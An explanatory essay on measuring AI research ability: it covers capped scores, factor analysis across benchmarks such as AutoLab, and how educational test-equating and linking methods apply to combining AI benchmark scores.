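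Open-ended scores also preserve measurement errors that a cap would hide. Anthropic found that its training speedup results depended on which processor each run got, so it repeated the test on fixed hardware. Claude Sonnet 4.6's speedup rose from 22-fold to 36-fold and Opus 4.6's from 30-fold to 31-fold, which put Sonnet ahead. If scores had been capped at fourfold, the speedup Anthropic equates with four to eight hours of human work, the two models would have tied both times.

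### Working with capped scores

Evaluators who keep a cap can treat a score of 1 as censored, meaning they know only that the uncapped score is at least 1. Standard statistical methods for censored data, such as the Tobit model, assume that the uncapped scores follow some curve, usually a bell curve. The evaluator chooses the curve that makes all the observations together most likely. This calculation uses the likelihood of the exact value for each uncensored score, and the likelihood of any value of 1 or more for each censored score.

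For the newer model in the example above, the observations are 0.4 and two scores of at least 1. The best-fitting bell curve has an average of 1.24. If the evaluator assumes instead that the logarithms of the scores follow a bell curve, the estimated average is 2.6. The true uncapped average is 1.60. Three tasks are too few for this method, but more tasks wouldn't remove the difficulty, because capped scores provide no evidence about the shape of the curve above the cap. Censoring describes the data more accurately than treating every capped score as exactly 1, but the resulting average depends largely on the assumed shape of the curve.

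The median needs no such assumption if fewer than half of the tasks are at the cap. In the example, two of the three tasks are at the cap, so the newer model's median is 1.0 with the cap and 2.0 without it. AutoLab has far fewer capped scores. The median of Claude Opus 4.6's 36 task averages is about 0.70, compared with 0.51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its lead doesn't depend on ceilings or floors. GLM-5 has a higher median than MiMo-V2.5-Pro (0.49 compared with about 0.42) but a lower mean. A trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest scores before averaging, uses more of the tasks than the median does. Both methods ignore real progress at the extremes, as the median did on the hardest Atari games.

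The simplest remedy is to report how many tasks are at each end of the scale. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 1.00 on four of AutoLab's 36 tasks and 0.00 on two, while Qwen 3.6 Plus averaged 0.00 on eleven. These counts distinguish an agent that scores 0.5 on everything from one that scores 1 on half the tasks and 0 on the rest, though both average 0.5. Evaluators can also publish the raw scores, so that others can rescore old results against a harder reference. Readers can't tell from a capped score of 1.00 whether Claude's text-search program was 17 or 170 times as fast as the baseline.

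## Whether the tasks measure the same ability

A single scale of AI research ability requires one underlying ability to account for most of the differences between models across the tasks. An evaluator could normalize and average a model's results in kernel writing, poetry and chess, but the average would measure an ability only if models that were good at one were generally good at the others.

Charles Spearman proposed an idea of this kind for people in 1904, after he noticed that scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated. In its simplest form, his model is

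score on a task = constant + loading × ability + part specific to that task

In a one-factor model, a task's loading is how strongly its scores depend on the shared ability. If every task's scores are rescaled to have the same spread, the correlation between two tasks should equal the product of their loadings, so tasks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. The one-factor model allows tasks to differ in difficulty and in how far they spread AI models apart, but it doesn't allow for some AI models doing well on a group of tasks, such as the GPU tasks, for a reason unrelated to the shared ability.

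### Evidence from general benchmarks

General AI benchmarks fit this model fairly well. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared AI models' rankings on benchmarks of mathematics, coding, reasoning and other skills. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If mathematics and coding were largely separate abilities, the correlation across categories should be much lower.

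Factor analysis uses such correlations to estimate the hidden quantities, or factors, that could have produced them. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports an analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading on it above 0.76. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used a related method, principal component analysis, whose first component is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. For 19 models on five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. In human intelligence tests, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60%.

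### How progress can look like one ability

These correlations can be misleading because newer models are better than older ones at almost everything. Suppose two older and two newer models each attempt two tasks.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Older model A | 1 | 2 |
| Older model B | 2 | 1 |
| Newer model C | 9 | 10 |
| Newer model D | 10 | 9 |

Across all four models, scores on the two tasks correlate at 0.97. Within each generation they correlate at −1, because the model that is better at one task is worse at the other. The overall correlation reflects only the jump between generations and would mislead anyone choosing between C and D.

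Using ranks helps less as more generations are included. The rank correlation in this example is 0.6, but it would be 0.94 with five generations of the same kind. Epoch AI warns that its own correlations have this problem. METR's time horizons, for instance, cover models from a 2019 version of GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark.

One remedy is to subtract the trend. Krakauer fitted a line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analyzed how far each model scored above or below it. The first component's share dropped from 90% to 77%. All the correlations stayed positive, averaging 0.71, so a model that scored above the trend on one benchmark usually did so on the others too.

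Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, made a similar correction with more data: 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A configuration is a model with a particular reasoning setting. The correction lowered the first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. But the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33 points, so 96 configurations were too few to tell whether release date explained none of the first factor's dominance or a large part of it.

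Correcting for release date doesn't account for differences in model size. A company may release a large and a small model on the same day, and the large one will usually be better at nearly everything. Some of the remaining correlation may therefore reflect how much computing power went into each model.

Krakauer also analyzed models from each period separately. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, and 64% among four models from late 2024 onward. Krakauer interprets this as models becoming more specialized. But four unrelated benchmarks given to four models would typically produce a first component that explains about 60% by chance, so the 64% is very weak evidence for or against this.

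### What the first factor leaves out

A strong general factor can coexist with narrower abilities. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures for the results of more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. They favored one with a general factor, closely tied to model size, plus a separate factor for each benchmark, and called the assumption of a single dimension "untenable".

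Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by the general factor alone, after correcting for influences such as who had submitted each model. The new ranking was broadly similar to the original leaderboard, with a rank correlation of 0.86. About 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 10%, but only one stayed in the top 1%. An index can therefore separate strong models from weak ones without reliably identifying the best one.

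Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second dimension in the scores behind Epoch's capability index. The first dimension accounted for about half the variance. The second was only slightly larger than random data would produce, but it had a recognizable pattern. Models at one end were good at agentic tasks and poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models at that end were all Claude models, and GPT-5 was at the other end. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models on a single scale using much the same data, also notes that one model may be better at coding and another at understanding images.

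Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce nearly the same benchmark scores, at least until developers stopped investing in all the abilities at once. Epoch AI considers the second component slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents had not made its models exceptional at mathematics.

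### AutoLab's four categories

General benchmarks mostly consist of short questions, so their correlations may not carry over to research tasks that take hours. AutoLab's four categories of tasks provide a more direct test. In *Beyond Final Scores*, seven models made three attempts at each task, with these results:

| Category | Highest average | Highest average of best runs | Gap between best and worst average |
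|---|---|---|---|
| Model development | Claude Opus 4.7, 0.79 | Claude Opus 4.7, 0.83 | 0.26 |
| System optimization | Claude Opus 4.7, 0.68 | Claude Opus 4.7, 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Puzzles | GLM-5.2, 0.88 | GLM-5.2, 0.93 | 0.15 |
| GPU programming (CUDA) | Claude Opus 4.7, 0.62 | GPT-5.5, 0.72 | 0.40 |

The gap was much larger on the CUDA tasks than on the puzzles, which is consistent with a single ability because tasks can have different loadings. Every model also averaged at least 0.73 on the puzzles, which left little room for them to differ. The unequal gaps do affect the index. Opus 4.7 led DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 0.237 overall, and the four CUDA tasks contributed 0.045 of that lead, while the ten puzzles contributed 0.034.

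Changes in the models' order are more relevant, but they were small. GLM-5.2 beat Opus 4.7 on the puzzles by 0.03. On the CUDA tasks, GPT-5.5's best runs beat Opus 4.7's by 0.02, although GPT-5.5's average was 0.12 lower. Rank correlations between categories, calculated from the published averages, range from 0.68 to 0.93. A single ability plus some luck could easily produce that pattern.

In the study, models differed more clearly in how they reached their scores. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar overall averages (0.66 and 0.65) and identical scores for how quickly they found promising directions. GPT-5.5 was better at turning ideas into working code (0.96 vs. 0.89), while Gemini was better at keeping its gains and recovering from setbacks (0.92 vs. 0.86). Gemini's advantage is hard to interpret because it committed only about 2.5 versions per task for scoring, compared with ten for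 GPT-5.5, so it had fewer chances to suffer a setback.

Xu and colleagues found more disagreement between categories in their original AutoLab results for eleven models. Claude Opus 4.6 led all four categories, but Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second overall and seventh on model development. MiniMax M2.7 and Kimi K2.6 both scored 0.42 on model development, but on system optimization MiniMax scored 0.25 and Kimi scored 0.52.

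In AutoLab, the models' average scores on CUDA, puzzles and system optimization correlate with one another at 0.73 to 0.83. Model development correlates with those three at only 0.42 to 0.51, and without Claude Opus 4.6 the correlations fall to between 0 and 0.16. Among the other ten models, skill at speeding up programs therefore barely predicted skill at developing models. Model development, which covers training and fine-tuning, is arguably the part of AutoLab closest to AI research, but the overall score represents it least well for these models.

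Successive models from the same company also improved unevenly. Between MiMo-V2-Pro and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, the average rose by 0.19 on puzzles and 0.12 on model development but fell by 0.09 on CUDA. There were only four CUDA tasks, so the fall could be due to chance. If it is real, it fits the contingent world better than the deep world.

The two studies used the same tasks but got different results for model development. In *Beyond Final Scores*, model development scores correlate with scores in the other categories at 0.68 or more, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks second of seven in that category. That study used mostly newer models and a different scaffold. Whether a suite measures one ability therefore depends on the models and scaffolds as well as the tasks, so evaluators need to check again as models change.

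Even a strong common factor may not be research ability. Xu and colleagues found that final scores depended less on the quality of an agent's first attempt than on its persistence in measuring and revising its work. In an experiment in *Beyond Final Scores*, models wrote down lessons from one task and used them on others. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average rose by 0.093, and its number of zero scores fell from 13 of 57 to none. Its lessons were mostly about checking constraints, verifying results and undoing bad changes. So part of what AutoLab's tasks have in common may be work habits that written notes can change.

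### What a dozen models can establish

Suites of research tasks are expensive to run, so evaluators often have results for only about a dozen models. With twelve models, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.42 to 0.94 for a correlation of 0.8, and about −0.10 to 0.83 for a correlation of 0.5. The difference between AutoLab's model-development correlations and the rest could therefore be due to chance.

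Measurement error makes such comparisons harder still. If two categories measure the same ability imperfectly, the correlation between them will be lower than 1:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

A category's reliability is the expected correlation between its average score and the average from another equally good set of tasks. If two categories have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, a true correlation of 1 between them would appear as 0.63. With only ten models, that correlation could then come out near zero by chance. More tasks and more attempts would raise the reliability, but they wouldn't make up for having so few models.

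Twelve models are enough to detect a strong common factor. If the 36 tasks had nothing in common, the first component would still, by chance, account for about a fifth of the variance among twelve models. A share of 60% would be good evidence that the tasks had something in common, though that common factor could be general progress.

The number of additional factors is much harder to determine. Zhu notes that one earlier study found three factors in 29 models and another found eight in 60, and that the count depends partly on the rule for deciding which factors are real. Zhu's own rule kept only one factor. A second factor had to be stronger than 95% of those found in random data, which meant a strength above 1.57, but its strength was only 0.91.

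Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use, a single average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was statistically significant with the methods that predicted best, but it reversed with another family of methods. The single average therefore captured most of the variation in these scores but probably missed some information.

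Adding older and smaller models would make the correlations more precise, but it would also widen the range of general ability, so that overall progress could again be mistaken for a single ability. Testing more models of similar age and size would avoid this, if enough of them exist. Evaluators can also show an exception to a single scale with just two models. If one reliably beats the other on a large set of GPU tasks but reliably loses on a large set of fine-tuning tasks, no single score per model can describe both results, whatever the correlation across other models.

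### A trait or a bundle

People who defend an index may mean that it measures a trait, which is an ability that models have to different degrees and that causes their scores. Or they may mean that it summarizes scores on a set of tasks that somebody chose because they matter.

A consumer price index averages the prices of bread, rent, clothing and other goods, weighted by how much households spend on each. Rent can rise while clothing gets cheaper, but people generally accept the index as valid even though the two prices don't measure the same thing. The index is useful because it tracks the cost of what people buy.

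The trait defense needs evidence of a single dimension, and a large first factor isn't enough. Krakauer recounts psychologists' long-standing objections to treating Spearman's general factor as a cause. Tests would also correlate if each drew on an overlapping sample of many small skills, or if separate skills helped one another develop. If the trait defense succeeds, evaluators can replace one task with another that has a similar loading, and expect a model with a high score to do well on research tasks outside the suite. The strictest methods of linking two tests also require both to measure the same construct.

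The tasks in a bundle don't all have to measure the same ability, but their weights need to be justified. Replacing a task changes what the index measures, and a high score is evidence only about the kinds of work in the bundle. An index of AI research could reasonably weight each kind of work by the share of researchers' time it takes, or by how much faster research would go if AI did it. AutoLab instead weights every task equally, which gives puzzles 28% of the total and model development 19%.

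Suppose a laboratory weights the four categories by how it spends its research time: 60% on model development, 20% on system optimization, 20% on GPU programming and none on puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro then falls from second to fifth among Xu and colleagues' eleven models, behind Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 stays first with any weights because it leads in all four categories, but Gemini's second place depends on whether puzzles should get more than a quarter of the weight.

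## Equating and the weaker ways of linking tests

Educational testers have converted scores from one test to another for about a century, and they require much more than a common factor before treating two scores as interchangeable. They call any method of relating scores on two tests linking, and reserve "equating" for the strictest kind. AI researchers often use "equating" more loosely. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) describes fitting 148 very different benchmarks to one ability scale as "score equating". An educational tester would call that linking, not equating, because a model's scores on those benchmarks aren't interchangeable.

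### Two forms of one exam

The SAT, an American college admission exam, has different questions on each major test date. Its publisher builds every version, or form, to the same blueprint, but some forms still turn out slightly harder than others, and students who took those would lose points. Equating corrects for the difference, so that a score of 600 means much the same on every form. The US Army faced the same problem in the First World War, when it gave recruits an intelligence test called the Army Alpha in several forms to prevent cheating. The designers assigned questions to forms at random, checked how hard each form was, discarded the unsuitable forms and used scores from the rest without adjustment.

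To measure how much harder one form is, testers have to separate the difficulty of the questions from the ability of the people who answered them. Moses and the National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) describe three main ways to collect the data:

- The same people take both forms. Tiredness or practice can affect the second score, so testers may have half the group take the forms in the opposite order.
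- Two random halves of a large group take one form each. Nobody sits two exams, but the study needs more people.
- Different groups, such as the students of March and those of June, take different forms that share some questions.

The shared questions are a linking anchor. Suppose the March group averages 60 points on its form and the June group averages 55 on its form. If both groups average 12 on the 20 shared questions, the groups are about equally able, and the June form is about 5 points harder. If the June group averages only 11 on those questions, part of the 5-point gap probably comes from weaker students. As von Davier and Liu (2006) make clear in *Population Invariance of Test Equating and Linking*, testers still have to assume something they can't check, because neither group took the other group's form.

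A linking anchor has to be common to both of the tests it links. Two versions of a task suite could be linked through the tasks they share, and two different tasks through a group of models that attempt both. Scoring anchors can't link tasks, because each baseline or reference solution belongs to a single task.

Evaluators who update a suite could keep some old tasks as an anchor to link the two versions. The anchor has to resemble the whole test in content, and testers have long recommended that it contain at least 20 questions or 20% of the test. A fifth of RE-Bench would be one or two tasks. Leaked solutions can also bias the link. If newer models saw solutions to the shared tasks during training, they will do very well on those tasks and only moderately on the new ones. The evaluator would then conclude that the new tasks are unusually hard and wrongly adjust the newer models' scores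 upward.

### The formulas

The simplest way to convert a score *x* on form X to the scale of form Y is linear:

aligned score = mean of Y + (spread of Y ÷ spread of X) × (*x* − mean of X)

The spread here is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a score from the mean. The formula gives the score on Y that is as many standard deviations from the mean of Y as *x* is from the mean of X.

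The equipercentile method matches ranks instead:

aligned score = G⁻¹(F(*x*))

F(*x*) is the share of the group that scores *x* or lower on form X, and G⁻¹ gives the score on form Y with the same share at or below it. A score at the 90th percentile on one form converts to the score at the 90th percentile on the other. The two methods agree when the score distributions on both forms have the same shape.

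Neither formula requires the tests to be alike. Suppose a group of AI models attempts a kernel task and a loss task, both with normalized scores where higher is better. The kernel scores have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and the loss scores have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10. A kernel score of 1.4 is one standard deviation above the mean, so it aligns with a loss score of 0.40.

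That calculation would work equally well for kernels and chess. It would even work for two sets of random numbers, though Moses points out that the result would have no predictive value. Perie says in *Comparability Across Different Assessment Systems* that testers can link most tests statistically, even those that don't meet the principles of comparability. Testers therefore judge a link by what the tests have in common and how the link behaves.

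### Six requirements

Moses lists six requirements for calling a link an equating:

1. Both tests measure the same construct.
2. People take both tests under the same conditions.
3. Both tests are highly reliable, and equally so.
4. Test takers at every level of ability have no reason to prefer one test to the other. Testers call this equity.
5. The conversion is the same whichever group of people the testers use to calculate it. This is population invariance.
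6. Converting from X to Y and back again returns the original score. This is symmetry.

No real exam fully meets all six requirements, and critics have called them vague, impractical or impossible. Frederic Lord, who wrote the football-numbers parable, proved that strict equity is possible only for scores free of measurement error. Publishers can still come close by building both forms of an exam to the same blueprint, but research tasks of different kinds start much further from meeting the requirements.

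The kernel, loss and fine-tuning tasks are meant to test different skills, though those skills may well be correlated. The National Research Council used reading and mathematics as its extreme example of a misleading link. A formula could convert one score to the other, but a student's mathematics score still couldn't be interpreted in terms of reading skills. Kernel writing and fine-tuning are more alike than reading and mathematics, since both involve programming and experiments, but they are still not two forms of one test.

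Evaluators have more control over the conditions, since they can use the same scaffold, tools and time limit for every task. But the same time limit can allow many more attempts at one task than at another. If an agent can time a kernel in ten seconds but needs an hour to train a model, in eight hours it might try hundreds of kernels but only eight training runs. Small changes in conditions can also affect scores. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tracks the achievement of American students, changed several details of its 1984 reading test, and its 1986 results showed large losses among 9- and 17-year-olds. Researchers later traced the anomaly to several very small effects, none of which could have caused it alone.

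Reliability probably differs between the tasks as well. A kernel with one subtle error may score zero, while a slightly flawed training run still produces a usable loss. The score on a fine-tuning task may also depend on which questions the evaluator asks and how another model judges the answers. According to old testing lore, a student who expects to do badly should choose the less reliable of two test forms, because it offers a better chance of an undeservedly high score. The developer of a weak agent would have the same incentive to choose the less reliable task, especially in a suite like MLRC-Bench that counts only the best of eight attempts.

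AutoLab's results illustrate the problem with equity. MiniMax M2.7 and Kimi K2.6 had the same average on model development, but Kimi's was about twice as high on system optimization, so no formula can convert one category's scores to the other's for both models. MiniMax's developer would prefer to be tested on model development, and Kimi's on system optimization. With so few tasks, luck could explain some of the difference, but equity requires that developers have no such preference once luck is removed.

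Symmetry is the easiest requirement to meet because it depends only on the linking formula. The linear and equipercentile methods always meet it, even when they link tasks as different as kernels and chess.

### When the population changes

Testers can check population invariance with data. Suppose the models in the earlier example are from last year, and this year's models average 1.6 on the kernel task and 0.35 on the loss task, with the same spreads. A kernel score of 1.4 is now half a standard deviation below the mean, so it aligns with a loss score of 0.30. Last year it aligned with 0.40, and only the group of models has changed since then.

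The conversion shifted because the newer models improved by 1.5 standard deviations at kernels but only 0.5 at lowering loss. The shift equals the difference between these gains, one standard deviation on the loss scale. If both averages had risen by the same number of standard deviations, the conversion would not have shifted.

Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, introduced a measure of this instability. It compares the conversion for each subgroup with the conversion for everyone:

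RMSD(*x*) = √(Σ *wⱼ* × (*eⱼ*(*x*) − *e*(*x*))²) ÷ spread of Y

Here *eⱼ*(*x*) is the converted score using subgroup *j*'s conversion, *e*(*x*) is the converted score using the whole group's conversion, and *wⱼ* is the subgroup's share of the whole group. With equal numbers of old and new models, the whole group's conversion turns a kernel score of 1.4 into a loss score of about 0.35. The subgroups' conversions give 0.40 and 0.30, each about 0.05 away, so the RMSD is about 0.49 standard deviations. For two forms of one exam, the RMSD should be close to zero.

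Equating requires invariance, so a conversion that varies between groups is good evidence that two tests can't be equated. But an invariant conversion can still be wrong. *Anchor Test Type and Population Invariance* reports that a linking anchor with unsuitable content produced unsound conversions that were much the same for different groups.

School testers worry about this even though their student populations change slowly. NCIEA's *ACT Score Drop Investigation Report* (2021) urged the company that runs the ACT, the SAT's main rival, to check for invariance more directly as the population of students taking the test changed. Populations of AI models change far faster, and *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) calls a population of models a "very volatile" reference point. A conversion between kernel and loss scores could be out of date within a few months.

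### Links that fall short of equating

When tests don't meet the six requirements, testers use weaker kinds of linking and make weaker claims about the results.

| Kind of link | What the tests are like | What a linked score is good for | Nearest case in AI research tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equating | Forms built to one blueprint | Replacing a score on the other form | Two versions of one kernel task |
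| Concordance | Similar tests with similar uses | Finding the score with the same rank in a particular group | Two suites of research tasks |
| Vertical scaling | Similar content, different difficulty and test takers | Following growth | An easier suite and its harder successor |
| Prediction | Any tests that one group has taken | Estimating a missing score, in one direction | Estimating an expensive task's score from a cheap one |
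| Battery scale and composite | Different subjects, one group | Comparing someone's standing across subjects, or adding up a total | An average over kernel, loss and fine-tuning tasks |

A concordance is a table of matching scores on two similar tests. American students can apply to college with either the SAT or the ACT, so admissions officers need a way to compare applicants. The official table matches an SAT total of 1200 with an ACT composite of 25. ACT states that the tables do not equate the scores. The College Board's *SAT and ACT Comparison* explains that matched scores have the same rank within a group of students who took both tests at about the same time. It also warns against using the table to convert averages because this can introduce errors.

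The ACT and SAT overlap heavily, but Moses notes that concordances between them have differed for men and women and across racial and ethnic groups. Much of the difference comes from mathematics, which made up 25% of the summed ACT score and 50% of the older SAT score that combined verbal skills and mathematics. If a group of students is one standard deviation above average in mathematics and average in everything else, and every part of each exam has the same spread, mathematics raises the group's average across the parts by a quarter of a standard deviation on the ACT and half of one on the SAT. The same ACT score should therefore correspond to a higher SAT score for this group than for others.

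A table converting scores between two suites of AI research tasks would have the same weakness. If one suite gave GPU programming 10% of the weight and the other gave it 40%, a conversion that was right for models from a company that specialized in GPU kernels would be wrong for other companies' models.

### Measuring growth with a harder test

Schools use vertical scales to follow children over several years. Eight-year-olds and ten-year-olds need different mathematics tests, so testers include some of the same questions in the tests for neighboring grades and use them to link each grade's test to the next. The scale covers a wide range of ability, but the amount of growth it shows depends on the questions. If schools teach division in grades three and four, children in those grades will improve quickly on division questions, and older children will improve much less.

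The choice of statistical method matters too. On several vertical scales from the 1980s, the spread of scores shrank from lower to higher grades, as if weaker students were catching up. Moses repeats a description of such a scale as a "ruler that bends". Scales built with other methods didn't show this shrinkage. Researchers suspected early estimation methods, tests that measured more than one ability, and unequal intervals on the scale, but never settled on a cause.

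AI evaluators face a similar problem whenever they replace a benchmark with a harder one. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared the time horizons of seven models on METR's Time Horizon 1.0 and its successor, 1.1. If the new version had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, a line fitted to the logarithms of the new horizons against those of the old would have had a slope of 1. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A tenfold difference between two models on the old version therefore corresponds to about a 16-fold difference on the new one. Anyone who joined old results to new ones without adjusting for this could mistake part of the larger difference for faster progress.

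Seven models are too few to estimate the slope precisely. Costa calculates that a study of this size would reliably detect a slope only if it differed from 1 by about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models. Most developers don't have 31 models that span the relevant range, and some old models can no longer be run.

Costa also compared MMLU with MMLU-Pro, its harder successor, using six models tested on both. The slope relating the two sets of scores was 1.31 with ordinary percentages, 0.98 with the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, and 1.98 with the logarithm of the percentage. Whether MMLU-Pro seems to stretch the differences between models therefore depends on the unit. Costa points out that MMLU-Pro isn't a new form of MMLU, since it has different questions and answer options and requires more reasoning.

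### Prediction

A developer may only want to know how well a model would do on an expensive task, given its score on a cheap one. The tasks don't have to measure the same construct for this, but some group of models must have attempted both. The standard formula is a regression, which differs from linear alignment only by including the correlation:

predicted score = mean of Y + correlation × (spread of Y ÷ spread of X) × (*x* − mean of X)

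If the correlation between the kernel and loss tasks is 0.6, the best linear prediction for last year's model, which scored 1.4 on the kernel task, is a loss score of 0.36, compared with 0.40 from alignment. The prediction is closer to the mean because an excellent kernel score is partly luck and partly skill that doesn't help with the loss task. At that correlation, models one standard deviation above average at kernels are typically only 0.6 standard deviations above average at lowering loss.

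Predicting a score on one task and then predicting back doesn't recover the original score. In this example, predicting back from a loss score of 0.36 gives a kernel score of 1.14, not the original 1.4. Predicted scores also vary less than real ones, with a spread of 0.06 for the predicted loss scores compared with 0.10 for the real ones. Filling gaps in a results table with predictions would therefore make the models look more alike than they are.

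The correlation also determines how much anyone gains from a link. Without a kernel score, the safest guess is that a model will get the average loss score. Using the kernel score reduces the typical error of that guess by these fractions:

with prediction: 1 − √(1 − *r*²)

with alignment: 1 − √(2 × (1 − *r*))

When scores on two tests have a correlation of 0.6, prediction reduces the error by 20% and alignment reduces it by only 11%. Neil Dorans argued that testers should publish a concordance only if prediction would cut the error in half, which requires a correlation of at least 0.866. Moses calculated that alignment requires a correlation of 0.875 to achieve the same reduction.

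Few pairs of tests are that similar. When Virginia switched from one publisher's school tests to another's in 1997, the two eighth-grade mathematics tests correlated at 0.81 among 596 students. In AutoLab, model development correlates with the other categories at only about 0.5 or lower. At a correlation of 0.5, alignment predicts scores no better than guessing the average for every model, and below 0.5 it does worse. With only eleven models, the true correlations could be higher, but the published results don't justify converting a GPU score into a model-development score.

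Even useful predictions can fail for subgroups. Researchers in North Carolina gave 2,824 students questions from both the state's mathematics test and NAEP, which let them predict the state's overall NAEP results with modest error. But they had to adjust the link by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups, so it wasn't suitable for predicting individual scores. In the example of the two generations of models, the shift was one standard deviation.

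When different groups take tests with different specifications, testers may only be able to link the scores by moderation, the weakest type of link on the National Research Council's list. In statistical moderation, they match the distributions of scores. In social moderation, experts judge which scores are equivalent. Anthropic's hour equivalences, which seem to be expert estimates, resemble social moderation. Such estimates can still be informative, but the Council considers moderated links valid only for very general comparisons.

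### Batteries and composites

An average score across research tasks is a composite score, like those that testers calculate from a battery, a set of tests in different subjects that the same people take. Testers often give the tests in a battery matching scales. In 1995, for example, the SAT's publisher reset its mathematics and verbal scales so that both had a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 110 among students who had graduated in 1990. A student with 610 on both scales was one standard deviation above those graduates' mean in both subjects. The equal scores showed where the student stood relative to that group, not that a point in mathematics was the same amount of ability as a point in verbal skill.

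Most suites of AI research tasks don't even offer that much, because evaluators set the scales with a baseline and a reference solution instead of a group's mean and spread. In the earlier example, a model that scores 0.6 on both tasks is one standard deviation below last year's average on the kernel task and three above it on the loss task, even though the matching scores make it look equally good at both.

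Unequal spreads also change how much each task counts. A plain average of the two scores nominally gives each task half the weight, but kernel scores vary four times as much. With a correlation of 0.6, the kernel task accounts for 84% of the variance of the average and the loss task for 16%. An evaluator could equalize these shares by dividing each task's scores by their spread, but the scale would then depend on which models were in the group.

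Composites can drift even when every component stays on a fixed scale. Suppose an evaluator rescales both tasks so that last year's models have a mean of 50 and a spread of 10 on each, and then adds the two scores. The mean of the total is 100, and its spread is

√(10² + 10² + 2 × correlation × 10 × 10)

With a correlation of 0.6, the spread of the total is 17.9. If later models become more specialized and the correlation falls to 0.2, that spread shrinks to 15.5, even if the mean and spread on each task stay the same. If totals follow a bell curve, a total of 130 would then put a model in the top 3% instead of the top 5%. Equating new kernel tasks to old kernel tasks, and new loss tasks to old loss tasks, wouldn't prevent this. Moses therefore recommends that testers maintain a composite's scale directly.

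Composites change more abruptly when someone replaces their components. In 2025, ACT made its science test optional and began to average three subjects (English, mathematics and reading) instead of four, while keeping the 1 to 36 scale. A student with 30 in those three subjects and 18 in science would have a composite of 27 under the old rule and 30 under the new one. According to *The Enhanced ACT Linking Study Report*, the company ran a study beforehand to link the new forms to the old ones, and another to compare paper and online testing. ACT also acknowledged that the new tests are slightly less precise because they have fewer questions. An AI developer that retires saturated tasks could similarly link its old and new suites by running several models on both before switching.

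### One scale for every school test

The US Congress once raised a similar question about school tests. In 1997, President Clinton proposed voluntary national tests in reading and mathematics. Opponents suggested that statistically linking the tests schools already used might make new ones unnecessary. Congress asked the National Research Council whether a single scale could connect the existing state and commercial tests to one another and to the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP).

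The Council concluded in 1999 that this was "not feasible". It saw little more promise in linking a smaller set of tests, unless the tests were very similar in several important ways. Differences in content, format, margin of error, use and consequences could each make a linked score misleading. Still, the Council found that a link between two tests might support some limited interpretations but not others, and that a link suitable for one purpose could be unacceptable for another.

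Its report describes an earlier project that nearly succeeded, the Anchor Test Study of the early 1970s. Researchers linked eight commercial reading tests, which made up almost 90% of the reading tests states were using. The study had a million-dollar budget and tested about 200,000 students to set national norms. Tests with similar content could be linked with reasonable accuracy, and the relationships were similar for boys and girls, though not across racial groups. But publishers had changed the tests by the time the results came out, so the links were obsolete.

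A link between two tests can also go out of date even if neither test changes. After Kentucky and North Carolina attached consequences to their state tests, scores on those tests rose somewhat faster than the states' NAEP scores. A likely reason is that teachers concentrated on what the state tested, so each new class of students found the state test easier, but not NAEP. AI developers have similar incentives to improve on well-known benchmarks. If they concentrate on kernel speed because it raises their score on a popular index, a given kernel score will gradually correspond to a lower score on other research tasks.

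### Models that can take every test

AI models are much easier to test than schoolchildren. An evaluator can run the same model on every task hundreds of times without earlier attempts affecting later ones, whereas a student who sits eight reading tests in a week will get tired or learn from the earlier ones.

Tests are easier to link when the same models take all of them. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used the answers of more than 3,000 models to five benchmarks. Li and colleagues divided large pools of questions into subsets and estimated the difficulty of each subset's questions separately. Because every model had answered every question, the models served as the linking anchor, and the researchers could align the subsets by matching means and spreads. They didn't have to assume that two groups were equally able, or worry that the order of the questions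 had affected the answers.

Research tasks that take hours are more expensive to run, so the data are usually much thinner. In the developers' published scores that Lin and Lin used, only 10.3% of possible model-benchmark combinations had a result. An evaluator with enough money could fill those gaps for every available model, but this would require running the missing combinations rather than repeating existing runs.

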